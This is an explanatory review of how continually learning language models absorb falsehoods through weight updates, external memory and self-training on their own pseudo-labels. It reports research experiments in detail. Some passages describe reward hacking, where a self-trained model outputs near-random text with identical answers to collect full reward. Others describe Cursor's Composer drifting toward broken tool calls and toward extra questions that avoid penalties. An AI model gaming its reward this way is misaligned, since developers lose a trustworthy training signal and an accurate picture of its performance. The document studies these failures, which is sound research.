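# How continually learning models can avoid absorbing falsehoods and their own errors

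## What a self-updating model stores, and how false claims get in

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. Continual learning means letting the model keep acquiring information after its release, such as a user's circumstances, a new price or a recent court ruling, without a complete retraining. The field's oldest problem is forgetting: networks tend to lose earlier knowledge as they learn new things. Another problem is that some of the new information is false, and a system that stores a false claim may keep using it long after the conversation or document that supplied it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because users misremember, web pages go out of date, and models make mistakes that end up in their own training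 data.

A write is any lasting change to what a model will use later. A candidate claim is a statement, answer or experience that the system might store. The system can store it in the weights or in an external memory, which is a collection of text or records that the system searches when it answers or acts.

### Writing to the weights

A developer updates a model's weights by training it further on new material. In supervised fine-tuning, the most common form, each example pairs a question x with a target answer y, and training lowers the loss −log p(x, y), where p is the probability the model assigns to that text. The loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so learning to reproduce a false answer lowers it as readily as learning to reproduce a true one.

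Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is cheaper: it leaves an original weight matrix W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices beside it, A and B, whose product serves as a correction:

W = W₀ + ρBA

If W₀ has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The developer chooses the rank r, which is small, and ρ scales the correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank 16 adapter for it holds 131,072, less than 1% as many.

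*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to use such adapters over a long run of updates. A shared adapter keeps training the same A and B throughout. A merged adapter adds each finished correction to the main weights and starts a new pair for the next batch. The choice affects how easily a developer can undo errors, as well as what the model remembers. A developer can detach a separate adapter to recover the original model, though this loses everything else the adapter had learned. After a merge, the developer needs a saved copy of the original model to recover it.

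Neither option holds information well by default. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 100 successive batches of question-answer pairs and then tested it on all of them. After plain sequential training, its average accuracy was 1.2%. The best single remedy raised this to 8.1%, and the best combination of remedies raised it to 34.9%. The test reused the training questions, so even the last figure measures recall of exact items and is weak evidence that the model could use them elsewhere.

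The best combination included replay, which mixes earlier examples into each new round of training. When the earlier examples are no longer available, the previous version of the model can generate substitutes. In this experiment, it generated 300 sequences before each new batch, and the model trained on them alongside the new material. Generated replay preserves whatever the earlier model would have produced, which can include falsehoods it had already absorbed as well as facts.

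Weight writes also have unintended effects on the model. *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) reports an earlier comparison on a single 48-layer model, in which LoRA training shifted the model's internal representations of general mathematics text by 64 to 97%, while updates confined to a lookup table inside the model shifted them by 26%. The paper's newer method puts all changes in a patch over that table, which can be removed to undo them. In a small prototype, this method retained all 16 facts after a second write, while ordinary gradient training on the same table retained 2 to 4. But the benefit disappeared when the questions were paraphrased, and on a larger model the writes slightly lowered accuracy on the tasks they were supposed to teach.

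### Writing to an external memory

An external memory stores information without changing the model's weights. The system saves a sentence or a short file, and software later retrieves it and places it in the model's input beside the user's question.

General-purpose assistants in late 2026 rely mostly on this second kind of write. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual life cycle of a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Telling a model in a chat that it did a good job therefore has no effect on its weights, a consequence that users easily miss and that the news outlet Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*.

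Chat assistants carry information from one chat to the next as text. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the possible sources as past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. The first version, from 2024, mostly saved things when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process now uses many conversations to write and update a description of the user. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, saves individual topics during the chat without being told to, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. Google's Gemini also retains key details and preferences from past chats by default. For software developers, Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a directory of files that the model creates, edits and deletes, and checks before starting each task.

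The clearest exception comes from programming tools. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its Composer model on its users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction, turns them into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, evaluates the result, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The full loop takes about five hours. For its Tab model, which suggests code as the user types, Cursor has said that releasing a new version and gathering data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, relaying TechCrunch, describes a start-up that sells retraining as a service, updating open-source models on feedback from its clients' specialised applications.

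Each kind of write can influence the other. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on. An entry in one person's saved memory can therefore contribute to training a later model, through the developer's pipeline rather than a live update.

### One claim through the write cycle

Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who mentions that a project deadline has moved to September, so the next conversation starts from the new date. If the user misread an email and the deadline actually moved to November, the next conversation starts from the wrong date.

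The claim arrives as an ordinary remark. Before storing it, the system passes it through a write gate, a rule or component that accepts, rejects or defers candidate claims. The gates described in the two companies' help pages sort mainly by relevance and sensitivity. For instance, Anthropic excludes government ID numbers and criminal history entirely, and excludes health and politics unless the user opts in. A project deadline passes easily, and it would be hard to check anyway because the user is normally the best authority on it. The system therefore stores an unverified claim, which is the first of three failures.

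Some claims can be checked before they are stored. For long software projects, Anthropic advises developers to mark a feature complete only once an end-to-end test confirms that it works. This rule is a small write gate, and the test is its verifier. A verifier is anything used to judge a candidate claim before storage, whether a program, a retrieved document, another model or a person.

The memory already holds an older entry that gives the deadline as June, so the system must next decide whether to replace that entry, keep both, or ignore the new claim. Handling this badly is the second failure. A false claim can replace a true entry, or an old entry can remain as a stale fact, one that was once true but no longer is. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asked for dinner suggestions in Singapore, went home, and later received a list of Singapore takeaways. OpenAI concedes that saved memories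 tend to go stale and eventually become incorrect or irrelevant. Its newer system rewrites entries as time passes. The Decoder reported that, on a test OpenAI designed and scored itself, the rate for freshness rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in a year, which is a real gain but still leaves a good deal of staleness.

The user then asks Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks, to plan the project, and the agent uses the stored memory to build a schedule around September. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a useful distinction here between influence and evidence, because a false memory item can cause an action without being evidence for anything.

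The schedule is saved as a file. Weeks later, the system opens it in another session, finds a September deadline, and treats this as confirmation of the memory. The system now has two matching records, both from one misread email. This is re-entry, and it produces the third failure, learning from one's own errors. Only a record of provenance (where each stored claim came from) would show that the second source is a copy of the first. Re-entry can also happen between different companies' products. Google's *Make the switch* invites users to ask their current AI app for a summary of their preferences and paste it into Gemini, which saves the details for later chats. Gemini receives any error in the summary as information about the user.

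When a model stores updates in its weights, the third failure usually takes the form of a pseudo-label, an answer the model produced that then serves as its training target. Training makes that answer more probable, whether or not it was right. Some designs have even more direct feedback. One of the two writing components that Wu tested reads the current memory while it encodes new evidence, so each write depends on earlier ones. It ran for 35,000 consecutive writes without numerical failure, which is good evidence of stability but doesn't show whether errors accumulate in the content.

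A filter on training data can cause the behaviour it is meant to prevent, as Cursor found with its model Composer. Composer works partly by calling tools, for example to read a file, and Jackson and colleagues at first discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. A broken call on a task likely to fail therefore never earned a negative reward, so training pushed the model towards making broken calls on hard tasks. The team fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. In another case, the reward came partly from the edits the model made, so asking the user a clarifying question carried no risk of a penalty. Composer asked more questions and made fewer edits until the team noticed in its monitoring and changed the reward. These were faults of behaviour rather than false beliefs, but the mechanism is the same. The system's own output returned as training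 data, and a flaw in the selection made an occasional mistake routine.

Attackers can plant claims through the same routes deliberately, yet none of the three failures needs an attacker.

### Why a wrong write costs more than a wrong answer

When a model stores something false, the error affects every later answer that draws on it, whereas a wrong answer does its damage once, in front of a user who has the question in view and may notice. Anthropic advertises that correcting a company's old name in one file fixes it in every later conversation, but an error written to that file would spread in the same way until someone found it.

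A false claim in memory is also harder to find, because the user sees the answer but not necessarily the record behind it. OpenAI can show the sources that contributed to a personalised response, but warns that they may not include every factor, and its memory summary also omits details. To remove a remembered item, a user may need to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, regular and archived chats, stored files and connected apps. Deleting the chat alone does not necessarily delete the memory made from it, and Anthropic gives the same warning about Claude. None of these deletions corrects documents or decisions that already relied on the claim.

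The weights generally have no single entry that can be deleted to undo a bad write. The dependable remedy is to roll back the weights or memory to their state before the write, but this also discards every good write made since. Wu's patch allows more selective removal because each change is stored in a known row of the table. Even so, zeroing the eight rows responsible for over 98% of one layer's disturbance on mathematics inputs also removed the improvement in prediction those rows had produced.

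### How clean a store a gate produces

One response to these problems is a gate that rejects almost every candidate claim, but whether this helps depends on which claims it rejects. Let π be the share of candidate claims that are false. The false-accept rate f is the share of false candidates that the gate accepts, and coverage c is the share of true candidates that it accepts. Contamination is the share of stored claims that are false.

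Out of N candidates, πN are false and the gate admits πfN of them. The other (1 − π)N are true, and it admits (1 − π)cN of those. Dividing the false claims admitted by all claims admitted, N cancels:

contamination = πf / (πf + (1 − π)c)

Take 1,000 candidates of which 30% are false, so 300 false and 700 true.

| Gate | False claims stored | True claims stored | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (f = 100%, c = 100%) | 300 | 700 | 30% |
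| f = 5%, c = 80% | 15 | 560 | 2.6% |
| f = 5%, c = 10% | 15 | 70 | 17.6% |
| f = 5%, c = 5% | 15 | 35 | 30% |

The middle two gates admit the same 15 falsehoods, but the stricter-looking one rejects 490 more truths, so the false share of its store is nearly seven times as high. If every record were equally likely to be retrieved, a retrieved record would be false about once in 38 times with the first of these gates and more than once in six with the second. In the last row, the gate admits true and false claims at equal rates, so the store is smaller than with no gate but has the same share of falsehoods.

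The ratio of false to true claims in the store, which equals π/(1 − π) multiplied by f/c, shows why. A gate affects this ratio only through f/c, its false-accept rate divided by its coverage. At 10% coverage, a gate would need a false-accept rate of about 0.6% to match the 2.6% contamination of the gate with 80% coverage. A report that a gate blocks 95% of false claims is therefore uninformative unless it also gives the share of true claims blocked.

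The formula describes the store at the moment of writing, and contamination can rise afterwards in two ways. First, some true claims expire. If 5% of the 560 true records in the second row later went stale, 28 more records would be false, and contamination would rise from 2.6% to 7.5% even if the gate made no further mistakes. Second, the system's own errors can re-enter as candidates, which raises π. If this made 60% of incoming claims false, the same gate, with f still at 5% and c at 80%, would produce a store in which 8.6% of records were false. Keeping f at 5% is optimistic here, because a claim the system has already recorded and acted on tends to look better supported when it arrives again.

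## Why training on unfamiliar facts can damage known ones

Training a model on true facts that it doesn't know can make it less accurate about facts it knew before, so even a filter that kept out every falsehood would leave this source of error. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, which tested a conjecture that several researchers had already made. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model, and here it means a wrong answer to a question that the model could previously answer.

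### The original experiment

Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its weights without consulting any document. The questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", came from entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. To find out what the model already knew, the team asked it each question using ten different prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question, and sorted the facts into four categories.

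| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not needed | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some prompts | Not needed | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size that contained different shares of Unknown facts, treating the other three categories as known. The model learned the Unknown examples more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. By 50 passes it had learned everything in the training set, and its test accuracy had fallen.

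A linear regression summarises the pattern:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of all training examples that are known and that the model now answers correctly, and U is the same share for Unknown examples. Suppose half the examples are Unknown. When the model has learned only the known half, K is 0.5 and U is 0, and the formula predicts an accuracy of about 40.6%. Once the model has also learned the Unknown half, U rises to 0.5 and the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%. In the actual runs with this mixture, accuracy was 43.0% at the early peak and 38.8% after 50 passes. Both predictions were more than two points too low, but the predicted drop of about 4.2 points was almost exactly right.

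A regression alone can't show that the new facts caused the damage, because K and U both rise as training goes on. Gekhman and colleagues therefore removed the Unknown examples and trained on the rest. Removing them made almost no difference when training stopped early. After 50 passes, however, models trained on the unfiltered sets did worse than those trained on the filtered ones, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Long training on the filtered sets did little harm.

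The most extreme training set contained only Unknown facts. After 50 passes, the model trained on it answered 55.8% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, compared with 98.4% for a model trained on HighlyKnown facts. Training on the less familiar MaybeKnown facts gave the highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, and longer training barely reduced it.

### Later replications and a wider pattern of damage

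Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model, and Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three open Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained the smallest on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on HighlyKnown facts left out of training. Accuracy on these reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the training set had no Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at around 96%. The two larger models finished 11 to 12 points lower than they did when trained without Unknown facts. They lost more, 18 to 19 points, on MaybeKnown facts, which they had known less reliably before training.

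Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, examined which kinds of knowledge this training damages. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university subject and university, and trained a model on facts about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of these familiar people and used the other 1,000 for testing. In a second version, they replaced all the training questions on one attribute with questions on the same attribute about people not covered in the model's earlier training. When they replaced the birth-year questions, accuracy on the birth years of familiar people in the test set fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, while accuracy on their death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%. Accuracy on real-world questions drawn from Wikidata also fell, from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%,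 depending on which attribute was replaced.

Part of the large drop may have come from a lack of practice, since the second model's fine-tuning data included no familiar birth-year questions. Dang and colleagues found that the damage grew slowly when they kept some familiar examples of the same attribute, and quickly when they removed them. A small batch of facts can therefore do more harm than its size suggests if every example of an attribute is unfamiliar. The damage also appeared in larger models, with Qwen2.5-32B losing 74% of its baseline accuracy on the affected attribute after a single pass. None of these experiments used a frontier model from 2026, so they don't show how large the effect would be in those systems.

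In a side experiment, Dang and colleagues trained on the same questions written as running text. With a batch size of 16, training on unfamiliar birth years reduced accuracy on familiar ones from 65.5% to 56.0%. With a batch size of 1, which means many more separate updates, accuracy fell from 41.9% to 1.9%. They concluded that the number of updates was probably what mattered, which is particularly worrying for a system that updates itself often.

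New facts can also turn up in answers where they don't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After learning a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model also used vermilion to describe sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers call this priming and measure it by dividing the probability of the key word after training by its probability before, then averaging this ratio over unrelated prompts on the same theme. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes a model that learned the false claim that mammals appeared 79 million years ago, and then used 79 for their running speed and the distance they travelled.

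Sun and colleagues could predict priming before training. It usually occurred if the model initially gave the key word a probability below about 1 in 1,000 in its original sentence, and there was very little priming above that level. The relationship held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models.

### Competing explanations

Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to guess. Fine-tuning rewards an answer to every question, so the model may learn to produce plausible names whether or not it has the relevant knowledge. Their best evidence is that the damage spread to types of question absent from training. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places made the model's answers about who founded a company less accurate. When they replaced the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model still answered stayed at 61.8% however long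 they trained it.

Another explanation is that training makes the new answer words too probable in general. The vermilion experiments support this directly, because Sun and colleagues measured the same word's probability before and after training. This explanation works less well for damage across different types of question, because making certain place names too probable wouldn't obviously lead a model to name the wrong founder.

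Dang and colleagues point instead to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its input. As the share of unfamiliar facts rose, the model's attention to the person's name in the question fell, and so did its accuracy. A penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its earlier state reduced the damage, which suggests that attention plays a causal part. But on the real-world questions, attention to the names fell even further under this penalty while accuracy improved, so attention to the name can't be the whole explanation.

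Kaplan and colleagues propose that the damage comes from interference between similar facts. They trained models on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned both kinds perfectly. Training on a million new facts lowered accuracy on known places by 39 points with the realistic names, but by at most 4 with the identifiers. In another test, with 10,000 facts, they mixed pieces of the two kinds of name. The drop in accuracy rose step by step from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names more closely resembled real cities in the model's internal representations.

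Their mathematical account treats the weights as a memory that links a vector k for each subject to an answer. One training step on a new subject n changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by approximately

Δ = η × g(y) × (kₙ · kₕ)

Here η is the learning rate, and g(y) measures how strongly the step pushes towards answer y. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' vectors. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. An identifier's vector overlaps with Milan's much less. The model keeps its old answer if that answer's lead over the runner-up is larger than the combined effect of these pushes, which would explain why MaybeKnown facts are damaged more. This account predicts which facts will be worst affected, but not by how much.

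Interference has the strongest support, because the experimenters varied the similarity of the names directly while holding the number of unfamiliar facts constant. A general habit of guessing should have done equal harm with both kinds of name, though the model may have learned to guess only about names that look like those in its training data. The explanations may also overlap, since leaked words and weakened attention could both be symptoms of interference. Dang and colleagues likewise found more damage where similarity was greater, though they compared the wording of questions rather than names. Tasks with similar wording but a different meaning lost 16.6%, compared with 6.7% for tasks with the same meaning in different words.

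Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on synthetic biographies and found evidence for two of these explanations. Training on new individuals quickly corrupted the associations the models had already stored, and the models made overconfident predictions about people they hadn't seen as soon as they had learned facts about particular individuals. It's unclear how much of the old knowledge is lost. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that some of it may remain in the weights but become harder to recall, which would fit separate evidence that a model's ability to check a fact survives further training better than its ability to recall it.

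### How well the remedies work

Stopping early protects old facts mainly because the model hasn't yet learned the new ones. That suits a developer who only wants to teach a style of answering, but it defeats the purpose of an update meant to add facts. Stopping early can also still damage old facts. Dang and colleagues found that accuracy on birth years and the other attributes had already fallen to about half its baseline after one pass.

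Filtering out unfamiliar facts has the same drawback, and so does training the model to say "I don't know". The second method also reduced the number of correct answers. At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is 36.3% of all questions. The model that always answered got 43.0% right.

Mixing in known facts helps, but the order matters. An even mixture didn't prevent the 15-point loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Dang and colleagues saved the known facts for the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy on familiar people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Even 5% worked much better than shuffling the same data. The comparison measured old knowledge, however, so it doesn't show how many of the new facts the model retained after the final stage.

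Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained models in stages. They began with MaybeKnown facts, tested the model again, and then trained on whatever had become MaybeKnown, along with some HighlyKnown facts to limit forgetting. The second stage raised accuracy from 32.98% to 33.80% for Qwen2-7B and from 39.16% to 39.59% for LLaMA3-8B. Further rounds did not improve Qwen2-7B's accuracy. The approach assumes that learning half-known facts makes unfamiliar ones easier to learn, but only about 3% of Qwen2-7B's Unknown facts had become MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown after the first stage, and some of those changes were random variation between tests.

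The most successful remedy in these experiments was self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the model from an early point in training and penalised the new model for departing from its predictions:

total loss = loss on the training data + λ × difference from the frozen copy's predictions

The weight λ sets the penalty's strength. The drop in performance on known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Low-rank adapters, weight decay and penalties on changes to the model's weights gave far less protection. On a more realistic set of 15,000 instructions, self-distillation reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

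This is a strong result for one round of training on small models, but it doesn't show what happens over hundreds of updates. Like generated replay, the penalty may preserve the earlier model's errors.

There is less evidence on rewriting the training text. Zucchet and colleagues stress that a model needs to see a fact in varied wording to learn the fact rather than the sentence. Varied wording helps the model learn new material, which isn't the same as protecting what it already knows. Sun and colleagues address that protection more directly with a "stepping-stone" method that augments the text and another that discards the largest weight changes. They report that the two methods reduced priming by 50 to 95% while the model still learned the new information.

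Storing a new fact in an external memory avoids this damage because the weights don't change. Fine-tuning can also be a poor way to store such facts. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of up to 80% on questions similar to the training data, but 0% on newly introduced entities with uncommon names. That study didn't compare fine-tuning with retrieval, which also has a weakness. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier work in which models handled unfamiliar facts poorly even when the facts were in the prompt.

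### The dilemma for a write gate

A write gate could avoid most of this damage by admitting only facts that the model already partly knows. But it would then reject every completely new fact, and the facts most worth learning are the ones the model doesn't know. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, a gate that accepted only HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown facts would admit 47% of all facts, and the model already answered about half of those correctly every time.

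Familiarity is also a poor guide to truth. Gekhman and colleagues had the correct answers when they sorted their facts by familiarity, whereas a deployed system has only a candidate claim. It can measure how often the model already gives the claimed answer, but that rate will be low for both new discoveries and falsehoods the model has never absorbed, and high for popular misconceptions the model has learned.

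Unfamiliarity is more useful for deciding where to store a claim that has passed some other check. Before training, a system can measure the probability of the claim's key word and the claim's similarity to facts already stored, and both help predict the damage to known facts. The system could send a surprising claim with many close neighbours to external memory, or train on it with self-distillation and then retest those neighbours. This rule is an inference from the results above, and none of the experiments tested it.

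## How self-training reinforces a model's own wrong answers

The training answers in the experiments above came from outside the model. A deployed system often has questions without answers, and one way to learn from these questions is to train the model on pseudo-labels, which are its own answers. Researchers have tried this mostly on mathematics problems, where software can easily compare final answers. They usually choose the pseudo-label by majority vote among the model's answers to the same question. If the most common answer is wrong, training on it can teach the model to give that answer every time.

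### The voting loop

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) describes a typical version of self-training. In each round, the model receives 16 problems and writes 32 solutions to each. Software extracts the final answers and takes the most common one for each problem as the target. Solutions that end in this answer earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable, then updates the weights once, and the next round starts with the updated model. The process never checks answers against the truth and relies on the fact that answers a model gives often tend to be right more often than those it gives rarely.

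Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and various other wrong answers 20% of the time. Suppose also that the most common answer always wins the vote and that each round doubles the winner's weight. After one round the weights are 90, 35 and 20, so the first wrong answer's share rises from 45% to 90/145, or 62%.

| Answer | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
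|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning wrong answer | 45% | 62% | 77% | 87% |
| Right answer | 35% | 24% | 15% | 8% |
| Other wrong answers | 20% | 14% | 9% | 5% |

In two rounds, the model's accuracy on this question falls from 35% to 15%, while its agreement with itself rises from 45% to 77%. If the right answer had started at 45%, accuracy would have risen to 77% by the same arithmetic.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the general rule. If p is the winner's share and the update multiplies its weight by w, the new share is

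p′ = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

In the derivation, w equals e^(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. Doubling corresponds to w = 2, or a β of about 1.44. A single real update moves the model only part of the way to p′, so each round in the table stands for several training steps. As long as the same answer keeps winning, its share approaches 100%.

He and colleagues also looked for this effect on individual problems. They trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each, and rewarded confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

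### Why more samples don't cure a wrong majority

A vote can produce a wrong label because the model's most probable answer is wrong, or because the sample was too small to reveal which answer is most probable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these errors for questions with two possible answers:

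U = B + (1 − 2B)V

U is the chance that the vote gives the wrong label, and V is the chance that the sampled vote differs from the model's most probable answer. B is 0 if that answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. U equals V when B is 0 and 1 − V when B is 1, because in the second case the vote can be right only if it differs from the most probable answer.

Drawing more samples reduces V but leaves B unchanged. The binomial formula gives these approximate chances of a wrong label:

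| Chance that a single answer is right | 33 samples | 101 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 2% |
| 40% | 88% | 98% |

The extra samples help in the first row and hurt in the second. They also hurt in the earlier illustration, where the right answer starts at 35% and its main rival at 45%. The right answer would still win the vote by luck roughly a quarter of the time with 32 samples, but only about 2% of the time with 320.

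Wang and colleagues tried sample sizes of 16, 32 and 64 on 83 competition problems. Larger samples made the pseudo-labels less variable and the training steadier, as the formula predicts. But the samples alone can't reveal a wrong majority, because a consistently wrong model produces the same strong agreement as a consistently right one. The team therefore addressed only sampling error, with a method that updates the model more cautiously when the vote is split. The method matched or beat the best of three rival methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test.

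On AIME25, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, two of the five models started at 0.8% and 0.3% accuracy, and all four methods collapsed on both. In one of these runs, the pseudo-labels chosen by majority vote were almost always wrong, yet agreement between the model's answers rose towards 100% as its accuracy fell to zero. Correcting a wrong majority requires information from outside the vote, for example from a tool that checks the answers before the system counts them.

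### Early gains and later collapse

Voting often works well at first. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. At its best, the self-trained model was about twice as accurate as the original. With two of the training sets, it roughly matched a model trained on the true answers.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on the true answers kept bringing gradual improvement. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Identical answers always agree, so this behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking, earns the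 full reward without solving anything.

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They compared voting with four rewards for confidence on a smaller Qwen model, tuning each one separately. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse, though in different ways. One reward favoured very short answers, and two others encouraged repetition. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The timing also depended on the starting model. A base version of Llama 3.1 failed by step 40, whereas for a Qwen model that had already been trained further, more than 80% of the rewards continued to match the true ones. In a study of 127 simulated lives of nightly training, *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports a similar rise and decline when a small model judged its own work.

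Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they located with true answers to just 1% of the DAPO problems, or about 170. The peak came at almost the same step on every test set, so a small sample was enough to find it.
- They took all the pseudo-labels from the original model, so that the labels couldn't drift as training went on. This made training much more stable, with similar accuracy.
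- They trained on the easiest third of the problems, including a version that selected them by how strongly the original model's answers agreed. Accuracy held up over three passes and came close to that of training on true answers to the whole set.

Early stopping has the best evidence behind it, but it is awkward for a system that is meant to keep learning. The developer would need new correct answers to find each new peak in accuracy, and would have to stop self-training at that point. Fixed labels prevent the drift towards a single answer, but questions the original model usually got wrong keep their wrong labels. Selecting easy problems reduces wrong labels, but leaves out the questions from which the model could learn most.

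### When wrong votes cancel out

The 45% illustration treats a question in isolation. In practice, each update combines many questions and changes weights they all share. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that this is why voting works better than its error rate suggests.

A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the weights. Wilson and colleagues found that, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own gradient, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch. A single wrong label therefore does little harm, even on its own question, unless the other wrong labels push the weights the same way.

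If 100 errors of equal size push a model's weights in unrelated directions, their combined push is only about 10 times that of a single error, because the sum of unrelated pushes grows with the square root of their number. If they all push in the same direction, the combined push is 100 times that of a single error. The useful parts of the gradients share a direction, so in a large batch they overwhelm unrelated errors.

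To test this, Wilson and colleagues used the same responses from each of five models to calculate two updates, one based on the vote and one on the true answers. They compared the updates' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for opposing ones. After correction for sampling noise, the similarity was between 0.997 and 1.013 for every model, which is indistinguishable from 1.

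They then corrupted the true rewards in two conditions. They reversed rewards at random in one, and in the other they reversed about the same number using a single rule, which penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones.

| Approximate share of rewards reversed | Similarity, random reversal | Similarity, reversal by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
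| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors left the direction of the update intact even when 30% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, while the same number of systematic errors made the update push the model slightly away from the truth. This is strong evidence that the error rate of pseudo-labels poorly predicts the damage they do, at least for a single update.

Training could also correct wrong majority answers on questions outside the training set. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 training steps, it was correct on 13 of these, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would have changed. He and colleagues trained on one problem at a time, so they couldn't show the full extent of this effect, although they too found that training on one problem sometimes corrected another.

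Although the updates at each step were similar, self-training and training on true answers produced different models. On a test of 500 problems, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after self-training, compared with 84.5% after training on true answers. The errors from successive steps also shared a slight common direction, so they built up a little faster than unrelated errors would. These training runs used one Qwen model and lasted about 20 steps, whereas the DAPO collapse began after 400 or more. Cancellation of errors can explain the early gains, but it does not show that longer self-training is safe. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, which makes Qwen results harder to generalise.

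They expect voting to fail on subjects full of shared misconceptions, where many questions draw related mistakes. They also expect it to fail when a model trains repeatedly on the same questions, which gives the errors time to accumulate.

Results from He and colleagues complicate the prediction about repetition. They trained models for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. Models trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, although they saw each problem in the smallest set about 600 times. Collapse occurred with sets of 512 or more, which involved much less repetition. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model's answers to each problem in a small set soon all agree, so every response gets the same reward and the weights stop changing.

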